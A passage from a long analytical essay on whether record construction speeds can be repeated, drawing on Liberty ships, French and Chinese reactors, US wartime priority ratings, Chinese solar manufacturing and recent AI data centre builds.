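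Some of this slowness may have been a choice. S&P Global's European gas benchmark fell from €320 per megawatt-hour in August 2022 to €118 by mid-December, and in November 2025 the state operator couldn't sell all of its import slots at Wilhelmshaven. Germany might well have finished Stade sooner if it had needed the gas. The terminals show how quickly a common cause can fade, but they are weak evidence about what a country could do in a ten-year emergency.

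### Creating the conditions by policy

Governments could arguably create most of the eight conditions on purpose, without waiting for a war. Germany's special law supports this argument, since OSW judges that the first terminals could not have opened within a year without it. Because a law covers every project of a given type, applying similar laws to factories, mines and power stations would make quick approval normal for them too.

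But permission was only one condition for a fast build. The procurement notice for Stade cites the same law, but Stade was almost three years late. Laws that shorten consultation also don't guarantee that people will agree. Germany had reduced residents' formal say over the terminals, but they still got a ship moved at Brunsbüttel and helped drive another away from Lubmin.

Building quickly is also expensive. By April 2023, OSW estimated that the floating terminals would cost around €10.5 billion, up from €9.8 billion. Germany also planned 54 billion cubic metres of annual capacity by 2027, although the ministry forecast that the terminals would have to fill a gap of only about 20 billion by 2030. The surplus was deliberate insurance, so a delay at one terminal mattered less. A government trying to speed up construction across a whole industrial base could hardly afford to overbuild everything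 this much.

China offers better support for the view that record speeds can be repeated, since official support for industry there doesn't depend on an emergency. Yet new chip factories there took almost two years to build on average in the 2010s, by VerWey's count, longer than in Taiwan. Chip factories are harder to build than car factories, but the average suggests that even a government strongly committed to industry doesn't give every project the treatment Tesla received.

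Rapid growth driven by AI might become a lasting common cause of these conditions. If a new factory could pay for itself within a year, each month of delay would be very costly, and firms and governments would have a permanent reason to hurry. Far more than one project in ten could then have such backers. This urgency would also help spread conditions that one project can have without depriving another, such as a settled design, but it couldn't give every project first call on equipment, as wartime governments found when they set priorities.

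### What AI could and could not supply

AI could most directly supply design, planning and coordination, and there is some evidence that these matter. Jörg Strohmeier of GOLDBECK, a contractor at Grünheide, believes that digital tools can cut the time needed to build such a factory by a third. Johann Braun of the construction company Max Bögl assumes that employees spend two-thirds of their working day collecting and updating information. Both spoke to Voigt for an article published by Autodesk, which sells such tools, so these figures are probably too high. Grünheide used digital planning and still took much longer to build than Shanghai. Today's tools are a poor guide to what far more capable AI could do, but better planning wouldn't have changed who had to approve the factory.

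Suppose AI guaranteed every project three of the eight conditions: a settled design, coordination as good as a single decision-maker's, and, with enough robots, a large workforce. If the conditions are independent, the share of projects with all eight rises from one in 15,000 to one in 410. If a tenth of projects have backers, the share rises proportionally less, from 4.3 to 6 percent, because the backed projects would usually have had those three conditions anyway. AI would also speed up projects that lack some of the conditions, but this calculation counts only those that have all eight.

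But AI can't supply consent, land or grid connections alone. It could draft a permit application in minutes and predict most of the objections, but an official or a court would still have to decide. It could find the best site, but the owner would have to sell it or the state would have to take it. A grid connection needs both permission and physical work, often on land that belongs to neither the builder nor the grid company.

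The German delays were of both kinds. Better planning might have finished Lubmin's paperwork sooner, produced a quieter installation at Brunsbüttel, or exposed the trouble at Stade before the ship arrived. It would not have made the communities near Lubmin want an offshore platform, though it might have led the government to choose Mukran earlier. AI could have designed the connecting line at Brunsbüttel much faster, but the terminal would have stayed at half capacity until somebody laid the pipe. Robots could eventually do that work too. People would still have to give their consent, unless they had handed that decision to AI or lost the power to make it.

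## Whether speed carries over from one build to the next

Suppose that a builder has a committed backer, helpful authorities and a long series of similar plants to build. The later plants should go up faster, because the crew has already made its first mistakes. A *learning curve* describes this improvement, the fall in time or cost per unit as the number of units already built rises. The earliest published example came from aircraft production. The usual formula is

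time for unit *n* = time for the first unit × *n*^(−*b*),

where a larger *b* means faster improvement. Every doubling of *n* cuts the time by the same percentage. A saving of 20 percent per doubling corresponds to a *b* of 0.322.

At that rate, if the first factory in a series takes 24 months, the second takes 19.2 months, the tenth 11.4 and the hundredth 5.4. Practice alone could therefore bring an ordinary build close to the five-month record that luck produced in the lognormal example. But a single crew building one factory after another would need almost 13 years to finish ten. Ten crews starting on the same day would finish in two years, but none could learn from another's finished factory.

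The result also depends heavily on *b*. With a saving of 5 percent per doubling, the hundredth factory would still take 17 months. The rate can vary widely, as it did between American cargo ships in the Second World War and French nuclear reactors.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain, steam-powered freighter that the United States mass-produced to replace ships sunk by German submarines. The National Park Service's *Ships from the Home Front* reports that 18 shipyards built about 2,710 of them between 1941 and 1945.

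The early ships were slow to build. Shipbuilding History's *Oregon Shipbuilding* gives 131 days from keel-laying to launch for the *Star of Oregon*, the first Liberty ship from the Pacific Northwest, and another 95 days for fitting out. The Oregon Encyclopedia's *Kaiser Shipyards* gives only the 131 days as the ship's construction time, so here too the figure depends on whether fitting out is counted. By 1943, according to the same article, the industrialist Henry Kaiser's yards were averaging 42 days per ship. The French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship* gives an average of 70 days for the whole programme.

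In November 1942, Kaiser's yard at Richmond, California, launched the SS *Robert E. Peary* a record 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes after laying its keel. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Ship Launched* (1942), a newspaper report from that week, noted that this was less than half the previous record. Kaiser's Oregon yard had set that record of ten days two months earlier.

| Liberty ship | Keel-laying to launch (days) | Keel-laying to completion (days) |
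|---|---|---|
| *Star of Oregon*, Oregon, 1941 | 131 | 226 |
| *John C. Fremont*, California, 1941–42 | 126 | 273 |
| *Robert E. Peary*, Richmond, November 1942 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| *Benjamin Warner*, Richmond, July 1944 | 18 | 31 |

The figures for the *John C. Fremont* come from Shipbuilding History's *California Shipbuilding*. The *Benjamin Warner* was the last of 489 Liberty ships from Kaiser's Richmond yards, according to the World War II Database. So after 20 more months of practice, Richmond still took four times as long as its record. Bethlehem-Fairfield, a large yard in Baltimore, took 28 days at best, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*.

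Practice still shortened building times a great deal. If Richmond's first Liberty ship took as long as Oregon's, the yard's building time fell from 226 days to 31 over 489 ships. That is a 20 percent reduction with each doubling of the number built, the same as in the factory example. This is a crude estimate from two ships in different yards. On that curve, Richmond would have reached the *Peary*'s pace at roughly its 38,000th ship, about 14 times as many as all the American yards together built.

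### How Richmond built the *Peary*

Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* describes the method. Workers sent in hundreds of suggestions for saving time. They divided the ship into 97 large sections and finished more than half of the welding and riveting before any part reached the shipway. The engine was in place by noon on the first day. To save time at the fitting-out dock, they installed the deckhouse complete with coat hangers and inkwells.

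Much of the speed therefore depended on when the clock started, and the rest depended on having a great many workers. A Liberty ship needed about half a million hours of labour. If half of that remained when the clock started, nearly 1,400 people must have been working on the *Peary* at every hour until it left the yard. Others came just to watch, and the Grey River Argus' *War Items* (1942) reported that the yard had asked workers to stay away when off shift.

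Richmond couldn't have built every ship the way it built the *Peary*. A yard that puts four times as many people on each ship can work on only a quarter as many ships at once, so it would launch no more ships per month unless it was short of shipways. The *Peary* took thousands fewer hours of labour than earlier ships, but this may have been a small saving out of half a million. The country needed more ships, and the time one ship spent on the shipway was only a rough guide to how many it would get.

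Invention & Technology reports that later ships at the yard spent almost a quarter less time on the shipway because crews had learned from the record attempt. Builders couldn't repeat the record speed on other ships, but they could reuse part of the method, such as making larger sections in advance.

### Learning, equipment and quality

Falling build times may reflect improvements to the yard rather than learning by its workers. Richmond laid down its first freighter about three months after crews began driving piles for the yard, and managers kept altering the yard while building ships. They brought in huge cranes from the Grand Coulee Dam and set up a moving assembly line for deckhouses. A crew with no experience would have built ships faster in the 1943 yard than in the 1941 yard.

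Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records in the National Archives to separate these effects. His estimates of the learning rate changed when he took account of investment in the yards. He also found that part of the measured rise in output per worker came from lower-quality work. The 20 percent saving per doubling therefore reflects new equipment and reduced quality as well as learning. A company opening a second yard can teach its workers the methods developed at the first, but it still has to buy equipment such as cranes to repeat the part of the saving that came from investment.

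Hundreds of Liberty ships developed cracks, and a few broke in two. Invention & Technology attributes this more to brittle steel and square hatch corners than to haste. Half of the serious fractures began at those corners, where stress built up. Repeating one design spread the same weakness through the fleet, but it also gave engineers many identical ships to study. Their changes cut the number of ships cracking each month by more than 80 percent.

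### Reactors in France

France's nuclear programme had almost every condition that should help a builder repeat its speed. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in bulk and managed their construction under stable safety rules. It built 58 reactors to six successive designs. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler 2009) gives the average build time for each design, from the start of construction to first grid connection.

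| Design | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Construction period | Average build time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| P′4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

French reactors took 76 months to build on average overall, compared with 108 for a sample of American reactors. France kept up its speed through the 34 reactors of the first three designs, which were close variants of one another, but it didn't get any faster. If EDF had cut construction time by 20 percent with each doubling of the number of reactors built, it would have built the 34th in about 20 months.

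One likely reason is that the lessons came too late. The first of the 58 reactors reached the grid in 1977. By then EDF had started building the CP1 and CP2 designs, and it began the larger P4 that year. EDF had committed to dozens of reactors before it had finished one, whereas a shipyard could correct a mistake on the next ship a few months later.

The later designs took longer and longer to build. Boiteux, who ran EDF until 1979, recalled that whenever an engineer suggested an improvement, the company saved it for the next series and said "right now, we change nothing". Grubler thinks this discipline weakened after Boiteux left. The P′4 replaced parts of the original American design with French ones, and the N4 was new throughout. The N4's digital controls caused a great deal of trouble, and a flaw in its pipework caused a leak in 1998 that forced a redesign. The two N4 reactors at Chooz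 took 12 years from the start of construction to their first chain reaction, and another three to four years to enter commercial operation.

But some of the delay was deliberate. France had ordered more reactors than it needed, and after 1981 it spread the remaining work over more years to preserve jobs and skills. The N4's builders would therefore have needed less than the 126 months they took if the country had wanted the electricity urgently.

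### The dispute over French costs

Grubler also estimated that the cost of a kilowatt of capacity, after inflation, rose about 3.5 times between the early reactors and the N4. In the subtitle of *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), he called this "negative learning by doing", meaning that costs rose as experience accumulated. But he had no cost data for individual reactors, so he inferred their costs from EDF's total annual spending and assumptions about how spending was spread over a build.

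France's national auditors published the actual construction costs in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to show that Grubler's figures were about right for the first reactors but much too high for the last ones. Costs rose by a factor of about 1.5 from the first pair of reactors to the last, and by a factor of almost 2 from the first pair to the other N4 pair, at Chooz, both far smaller increases than Grubler had thought.

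Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also report that costs fell with experience of the same design, though not with experience of reactors in general. The evidence is rather weak. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and reactor size, build time and the number already built had all risen together. An ordinary regression couldn't separate these influences and showed no significant effect of experience. They then used a method that merges overlapping variables into a few combinations. It estimated that each earlier reactor of the same design lowers costs by about 0.6 percent and each of the same size by 0.5 percent, but each earlier reactor of any kind raises them by 1.2 percent. One more copy of an existing design adds to all three counts, so the effects almost cancel out. Taken at face value, these results show a flat learning curve, much like the one for the build times of the first 34 reactors.

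According to the auditors' figures, the first pair of reactors that EDF finished in each of the P4, P′4 and N4 designs was the most expensive of that design, and later pairs cost 12 to 23 percent less on average. Costs didn't keep falling after that. The last P′4 pair cost more than any other P′4 pair except the first. EDF's costs seem to have been higher each time it changed to a new design, and then to have settled at a roughly constant level.

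*Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, objects that claims of negative learning rest on two countries over two decades. That is a fair objection to treating negative learning as a law of nuclear power. But the dispute is about cost, and nobody in it denies that the later French designs took longer to build.

### Reactors in China

China is building reactors in series, with 37 under construction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Taipingling, for example, is to have six reactors of the same Chinese design, the Hualong One. The second began supplying power in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Second Taipingling unit begins supplying power* (2026).

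China's build times are short by current standards. Zhangzhou 2 took 62 months to build, while an Indian reactor that also reached the grid in 2025 took 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association, an industry body, says this is consistent with the benefits of building standard designs in series. Tianwan 7, one of four reactors in a joint project with Russia, reached the grid in October 2026, some 65 months after construction of the project began, according to Global Times' *Tianwan nuclear power plant Unit 7 in China-Russia cooperation project* (2026). Changjiang 3, a Hualong One like Zhangzhou 2, took about 66 months from first concrete to commercial operation, a later milestone than grid connection (World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026)).

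These three may be better than average. A United States government analysis reported by Asianet Newsable puts the average construction time between 2012 and 2021 at six years for Chinese reactors and about nine for the world. The world average has not improved since. The seven reactors that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years, according to WISE (2025), a campaign group.

China has kept up a pace across many sites that most countries can't match, but France built its first six reactors almost exactly as fast in the 1970s. The new Chinese reactors are larger, averaging about 1,100 megawatts, so there may be some progress that build times don't reflect. There is no sign, though, of the sevenfold improvement that American shipbuilders made in three years.

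### When repetition keeps its speed

A fixed design seems to matter most for carrying speed from one build to the next. When the United States tried to mass-produce ships in the First World War, each yard developed its own designs and competed with the others for workers and tools. Invention & Technology reports that the country built more than a thousand ships, but fewer than a dozen were ready before the armistice. For the Liberty ships, a government commission bought interchangeable parts from 500 plants and sent them to whichever yard needed them. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, a statistical study of French and American reactors, argues that standardisation can help because builders coordinate better when few designs are under construction at once, and because they learn from similar reactors built earlier.

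Steady orders keep construction experience in use. The French company that supplied EDF's reactors received no new orders from 1992 until it sold a reactor to Finland in the 2000s. Work on a reactor of the same new design began at Flamanville in France in 2007, and after one year the project was a year behind schedule. Grubler reports doubts about whether the necessary skills had survived the gap, though a new design would probably have caused delays anyway.

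Speed may carry over even if the workers change. Richmond's manager estimated that perhaps 20 of his 96,000 workers were experienced shipfitters. The yard divided the work into tasks that newcomers could learn in months. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found that wartime yards lost what they had learned much more slowly than earlier researchers had thought, and may not have lost any of it. Much of the knowledge may have been in the layout of the yard and the division of tasks, so it could remain when workers left. The organisation in charge seems to matter more than the individual workers. In American studies reviewed by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, experience significantly reduced reactor costs only when the utility managed construction itself.

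AI would probably help most with carrying speed over from one build to the next. An AI system that had supervised one build could use that experience to supervise a hundred others, and the experience wouldn't be lost when people retired or changed jobs.

Short cycles are harder to arrange. If construction time falls by 20 percent with each doubling of the number built, ten ships built one after another on a single shipway would take just over two years, with the first taking 131 days. Ten reactors built one after another would take 33 years, with the first taking 63 months. The United States completed the Liberty programme in less time than France typically took to build one reactor. AI could shorten the wait by using simulations to find mistakes, or by passing on lessons from the foundations to the next project before the building above them is finished. But some faults appear only when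 a plant runs, as the leak in the N4 did.

### Which parts of an industrial base are like ships

In the Liberty ship programme, the equivalent of a factory was the shipyard, because the ship was the product. Americans launched about 2,710 of the ships from only 18 yards, so they had far less chance to get faster through repetition at building yards than at building ships. Citing the programme as evidence that factories could be built ever faster means applying a product's learning curve to the plant that makes it.

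Much of an industrial base, though, consists of products that factories make in large numbers, from designs that can stay fixed for months or years. Examples include robots, machine tools, trucks, batteries, transformers and solar panels. Chinese manufacturers have expanded their output of solar panels enormously. All these goods are likely to follow something like the Liberty curve, at least until their makers run short of materials or factory space.

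Mines, dams, refineries and large chemical works are more like reactors. Each one has to suit its site, takes years to finish and is one of fairly few of its kind. Chip factories may have standard layouts, but they share another weakness of the French programme, because each generation of chips brings new equipment and processes. This may help explain why VerWey found that China's build times for them fell only slowly.

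Warehouses, data centres and simple assembly plants fall somewhere in between. Each stands on a different site, but a builder can reuse the drawings and finish in about a year. Tesla's later factories show that a template doesn't guarantee the same speed in another country.

Optimists could reply that more of the industrial base can be made like ships. Kaiser's yards did as much work as possible away from the shipway, and a builder could likewise make most of a power station in a factory and assemble it on site. Germany's floating gas terminals were similarly quick to build because they used ready-made ships. Supporters of small modular reactors hope to shorten nuclear construction this way. The hope is reasonable, but each site would still need digging, foundations and connections, and someone has to build the module factory first.

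Rapid technical progress could make it harder to keep a design fixed. EDF's engineers produced improvements faster than the company could safely build them in, and capable AI would produce many more. If a firm accepted every change, it would keep building the first of a new design, but refusing them all might fill the country with obsolete plants. Boiteux saved the changes for the next series, which worked fairly well when a series lasted several years. If AI made a design out of date in six months, a plant that took two years to build would be four designs behind when it opened, and its builder would have little reason to build the same one again.

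## What happens when many fast builds are attempted at once

A single crew building one plant after another would take far too long to build an industrial base, so most of the plants would have to go up at the same time. This creates two problems that an isolated fast build doesn't have. Builders compete for the same equipment, materials and skilled people. And where plants have to work together, the whole system can't run properly until the last one is ready.

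### Jumping the queue

Suppose only one company makes a certain kind of compressor. It delivers ten a month, and 100 builders have each ordered one. The *lead time*, the wait between ordering a piece of equipment and receiving it, is ten months for the last builder in the queue and about five months on average. If the last builder persuades the company to fill its order first, its lead time drops from ten months to three days, and its plant may well set a record. The other 99 builders each wait three days longer, which they will hardly notice.

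The other builders' 99 short delays add up to exactly the time the record-holder saved. If all 100 builders get the same favour, the average wait is still five months, and it will fall only if the company makes more compressors. Similarly, a builder who finds an unused compressor in a warehouse doesn't have to wait, but there may be none left for the next one.

The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the American atomic bomb project, wrote in its official history that the project could not have succeeded without its priority over other programmes. From September 1942 it could give its orders the highest rating in the country, AAA, when lower ratings weren't enough. This rating was valuable only because most other projects didn't have it. The District also tried to limit the harm to other programmes, for example by using silver in place of copper.

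### Waiting for the slowest plant

Suppose a system needs twenty plants, and each has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all twenty are ready on time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For the whole system to have a 90 percent chance, each plant would need a 99.5 percent chance.

In the lognormal example used earlier for the fastest builds, with a median of 24 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the slowest of twenty builds typically takes about 61 months (24 × exp(0.5 × 1.87)).

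| Plants needed | Chance that all are on time | Typical time for the slowest (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 24 |
| 5 | 59% | 43 |
| 20 | 12% | 61 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 84 |

If one of the twenty builders sets a record of five months, the system still takes 61 months. If all twenty become three times faster, it takes about 20 months. Making builds more predictable also helps. Halving the log standard deviation to 0.25 cuts the wait to about 38 months, even with the same median build time.

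A steel shortage or a bad winter can hold up every site, so real delays aren't independent. If half of the variation in log build times comes from causes that all the plants share, the slowest of twenty typically takes about 46 months instead of 61. But a bad year will then delay all twenty.

Planners can also start more plants than they need. If they need twenty interchangeable plants and start 25, the twentieth will typically be finished after about 35 months. If the twenty plants all make different things, a spare cement works can't replace a missing refinery, so planners would have to start two of each, or forty in all, to bring the wait down to about 38 months. The extra builds would also join the queue for compressors, making everyone's lead time longer.

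### Priority ratings in wartime America

The United States ran into both problems when it rearmed for the Second World War. Officials rated each military contract by importance, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how these ratings lost their value. The scale had three letters, A to C, with ten bands in each. An official who rated a contract A-1 was unlikely to be blamed if it was late, so A-1 ratings multiplied. Contractors could also pass ratings on to their suppliers, and usually chose A-1 as well.

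In November 1941, officials split the A-1 priority rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this "priorities inflation". Even the atomic bomb project had to keep moving up, from a general rating of AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944.

By the summer and autumn of 1942, factories were running short of materials. Scores and possibly hundreds of production lines closed for short periods, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of a US government history of the wartime administration. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, compared the scramble to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone", HistoryNet reports. Procurement agencies ordered more than manufacturers could make, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get a larger share of the materials.

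### The Feasibility Dispute

In January 1942 the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of the war economy, added up what the armed services planned to buy that year. The total was about $60 billion, although the lists were incomplete. The board estimated that the country could produce about $40 billion worth.

Two of its economists, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, led the challenge to the military's plans. Their method, described in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), used estimates of gross national product and the labour force, so it tested all the programmes together. An Army officer could show that the country had enough steel for his tanks, and a Navy officer that it had enough for his ships, even if it didn't have enough for both.

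The military thought high targets would be an incentive even if the factories missed them. This view had some merit, since output in 1942 came to 10 percent more than the supposed maximum. But the economists objected that excessive orders would also reduce the number of usable weapons. A manufacturer with too many orders hires more workers and orders more machines. Its suppliers do the same, and soon the machine-tool makers and mines can't meet their own orders without expanding first.

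Goods also piled up in the wrong places. *Full Tide of War* reports that some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. Supply officers were trying to finish equipment in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Nathan's committee found that factories were well ahead of schedule on easy items but well behind on the hard ones needed to make them usable.

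Nathan took these findings to the board on 6 October 1942. The combined programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, which his committee judged impossible. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, had urged the board to reject and suppress the economists' findings, according to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a Hoover Institution review of a book on the dispute. Other officers defended their programmes and demanded cuts in civilian goods instead.

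The economists largely won. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise their plans, and that autumn the Chiefs cut the 1943 goals for munitions and war construction from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. The $115 billion figure seems to have included more than those two categories. The Army's supply programme for 1942 had already shrunk repeatedly, from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in May. After a small rise, it ended at $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered.

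These were cuts to plans, and production was still growing quickly. In June 1943, the Office of War Information's *Victory* put that year's total war programme at $106 billion, 80 percent more than in 1942.

### Rubber against aviation fuel

By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber. The government responded with a crash programme to build 51 synthetic rubber plants, at a cost of about $700 million. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, lists boilers, valves, pumps, heat exchangers and stainless steel among the things the builders needed. Much of this equipment was also essential for escort ships and the refineries that made 100-octane aviation fuel.

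The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) gave the example of valves, which both escort ships and rubber plants needed. Planners might schedule the valves for each program perfectly, but if both orders went to the same manufacturer, at least one schedule would fail. The Institute warned that without some system of priorities, the builder with the loudest voice would win. Michael Madigan, who was in charge of building the rubber plants, similarly testified that an aggressive man could learn which offices to visit and keep shouting until he got his materials. His testimony is printed in the U.S. Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958).

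The two programmes also competed for raw material, since refiners could turn some of the same gases into either rubber or fuel. Officials from the petroleum agency estimated that rubber would take only 2,000 to 3,000 barrels a day from the fuel programme, about 1 percent, though their estimate left out two large refineries. The chemist Chaim Weizmann was more worried, and told the same inquiry that aircraft were easier to build than to fuel. If the officials were right, the shortage of equipment was a bigger problem than the competition for raw material.

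William Jeffers, a railway president whom the government put in charge of rubber in September 1942, won an overriding priority for his plants. Time reported that Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, complained that this had disrupted the fuel programme so badly that training planes couldn't fly. James Byrnes, who settled economic disputes within the government, let Jeffers go ahead with plants for 452,000 tons of rubber, which Time put at 43.6 percent of what an official inquiry had called for.

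Jeffers resigned a year after taking the job. His office announced that two-thirds of the plants were operating or ready, and that the rest would be complete by late October 1943 (Time's *Confident Exit*). But the three largest petroleum-based plants for butadiene, a main ingredient of the rubber, didn't open until February, April and August 1944. In 1943 the country made less than half of the 400,000 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber it had planned.

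Three other butadiene plants used alcohol instead of petroleum. They needed less equipment and simpler engineering, and all three opened in 1943. By the end of June 1944 they had made three-quarters of the country's butadiene. Field argues that the programme should have relied on alcohol from the start, which would have left more components for everyone else. Builders can sometimes avoid the queue for a scarce part by choosing a design that doesn't need it.

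Even with the synthetic rubber plants running, most rubber goods still needed some natural rubber in the mixture, and airplane tyres could contain no synthetic rubber at all. In 1944 the stock of natural rubber fell so low that synthetic rubber piled up unused, and building the synthetic plants faster would have left even more of it unused.

### What America built anyway

Despite all this, munitions output grew enormously. The table gives the War Production Board's estimates at constant 1943 costs, as reported by Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

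| Year | Munitions output ($ billion) | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 |

Output rose 22-fold in four years. The country built almost 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Forecasts based only on the shortages of 1942 would have been far too low. Kuznets thought new munitions plants were less efficient than established civilian ones, so the dollar figures may slightly overstate output in the early war years. His adjusted estimate of war output still rose by 68 percent between 1942 and 1943.

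Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942 to ration steel, copper and aluminium. Agencies such as the Army and Navy stated their needs, and the board gave each an allotment to divide among its contractors. An allotment worked like a ration ticket, so a contractor couldn't get around the limit with a higher priority rating. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the country was expected to produce, and the board gave them about 85 percent of what they asked for.

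Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the boom. When it became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. The board also allotted the agencies more steel than they passed on to their main contractors, which suggests steel was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think production started slowly because factories take time to build, then rose because war contracts were so profitable, and they compare the boom to a gold rush.

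Their evidence on timing is strong, but the plan was only one of the remedies. The cuts that followed the Feasibility Dispute came eight months before the plan became compulsory, so they could have helped even if the plan didn't. Total munitions output didn't speed up after the autumn of 1942, so the figures don't show that the cuts helped. Output might have slowed without them, but nobody can observe that.

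The early growth also came from hiring unemployed workers and converting civilian factories, which the country could do only once. *Full Tide of War* describes this slack disappearing between the spring and autumn of 1942, and output grew much more slowly afterwards. Part of the later slowdown was deliberate, because by late 1943 the military was cutting orders.

American industry also expanded its own suppliers. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once the government offered to finance new plants at little risk, and aluminium eventually became plentiful. The Independent Institute cites the Army's official history as saying that war plant expansion in the three years to 1943 equalled half of all manufacturing investment in the previous two decades.

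### Solar panels in China

Chinese solar manufacturing is probably the strongest modern case for stacking. Making a panel takes four main stages. Chemical works produce polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Other factories cut it into thin wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and assemble the cells into panels, or modules. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports the following output for each stage.

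| Year | Polysilicon (thousand tonnes) | Wafers (gigawatts) | Cells (gigawatts) | Modules (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 392 | 161 | 135 | 125 |
| 2021 | 505 | 227 | 198 | 182 |
| 2022 | 827 | 357 | 318 | 289 |
| 2023 | 1,430 | 622 | 545 | 499 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 753 | 654 | 588 |

Output at all four stages grew by a factor of 4.6 to 4.9 in four years, doubling about every 22 months. Competing firms in several provinces built many factories to achieve this. This growth is much better evidence about a buildout than any single record because it reflects the slow builds as well as the fast ones.

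Polysilicon plants take the longest to build, and for a time they held back the rest of the industry's expansion. A module factory is mostly an assembly hall, and a Chinese firm can typically have one running in less than a year. A polysilicon plant is a large chemical works and usually takes one to two years. In 2021, module output grew by 46 percent but polysilicon output by only 29 percent. The price of polysilicon rose from under $10 a kilogram in mid-2020 to more than $30 in 2022.

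The shortage ended because high polysilicon prices financed new plants, and their builders could get what they needed. China already had firms making the industry's furnaces, saws, glass and cell-printing machines, as well as plenty of construction workers and cheap electricity in several provinces. The solar firms were expanding from a large base, with designs and suppliers they had used for years.

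They also built far too much. The International Energy Agency expected the world's solar factories, most of them Chinese, to be able to make more than 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year by the end of 2024, over twice the expected demand. With that much spare capacity, a late factory delays nobody, because its customers can buy from another one. This is the same approach as starting 25 plants to get 20, but with a much larger surplus. But prices collapsed and the largest manufacturers lost billions of dollars, so private investors would be unlikely to pay for this much spare capacity in every industry.

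### Suppliers and scale

Attempting many fast builds at once worked best where suppliers could expand along with their customers. Aluminium and polysilicon were scarce at first but became plentiful after producers built more plants. The supply of valves and heat exchangers for the rubber and fuel programmes was harder to increase in time. A high priority rating moved an order forward without increasing the supply, so officials had to decide whose plants would be late.

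Chinese solar firms also had a much larger economy to draw on. The International Energy Agency estimated that China invested more than $50 billion in solar manufacturing capacity between 2011 and 2022, a total equal to about 0.3 percent of one year's national output. Investment was much higher in the boom that followed, but even $100 billion a year would have been well under 1 percent of output. The solar industry could take more steel, power and workers without causing serious shortages elsewhere.

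War production accounted for about 40 percent of American output in 1942, and the U.S. Naval Institute expected it to need at least 60 percent in 1943. Suppose an economy's total output is fixed for a year. An industry that uses 1 percent of it can double by taking another 1 percent from the rest of the economy. One that uses 40 percent can double only if the rest shrinks by two-thirds, and one that uses 60 percent can't double at all.

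Rebuilding a whole industrial base would be closer to the American case, but more extreme. An automated economy could begin as the United States did, by diverting goods from consumers and putting idle equipment to work, but it could do each only once. After that, it could keep building quickly only if the factories that make compressors, valves and steel multiplied as fast as the plants that use them.

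## AI data centres since 2024 as a test

The AI boom has led to a surge in data centre construction that tests both ways of repeating a record. xAI has tried to match its own speed on a larger site, while dozens of other builders have been working at the same time, often waiting for the same turbines and transformers. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 of these data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It includes slow builds as well as famous ones, so its data have less selection bias than a list of records.

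Epoch gives each site's size as *IT power*, the electrical capacity available to the computers. Total power is 20 to 50 percent higher because it includes cooling and other equipment. A site can therefore pass one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of total power months before it has a gigawatt for computing.

### From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 131 days from the first new road on the site to 100,000 working chips, close to the 122 days claimed by xAI, now part of SpaceX. xAI's claim to have doubled that number in 92 days is less certain, because Epoch dates the 200,000th chip to February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000. Epoch's date relies partly on when Musk announced the number, so the chips may have been running sooner.

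Building at record speed also left work for later. In September 2025 xAI was replacing the original chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch's estimate of the site's IT power fell by a fifth for about two months. The last chillers were out of use by February 2026, 17 months after the record.

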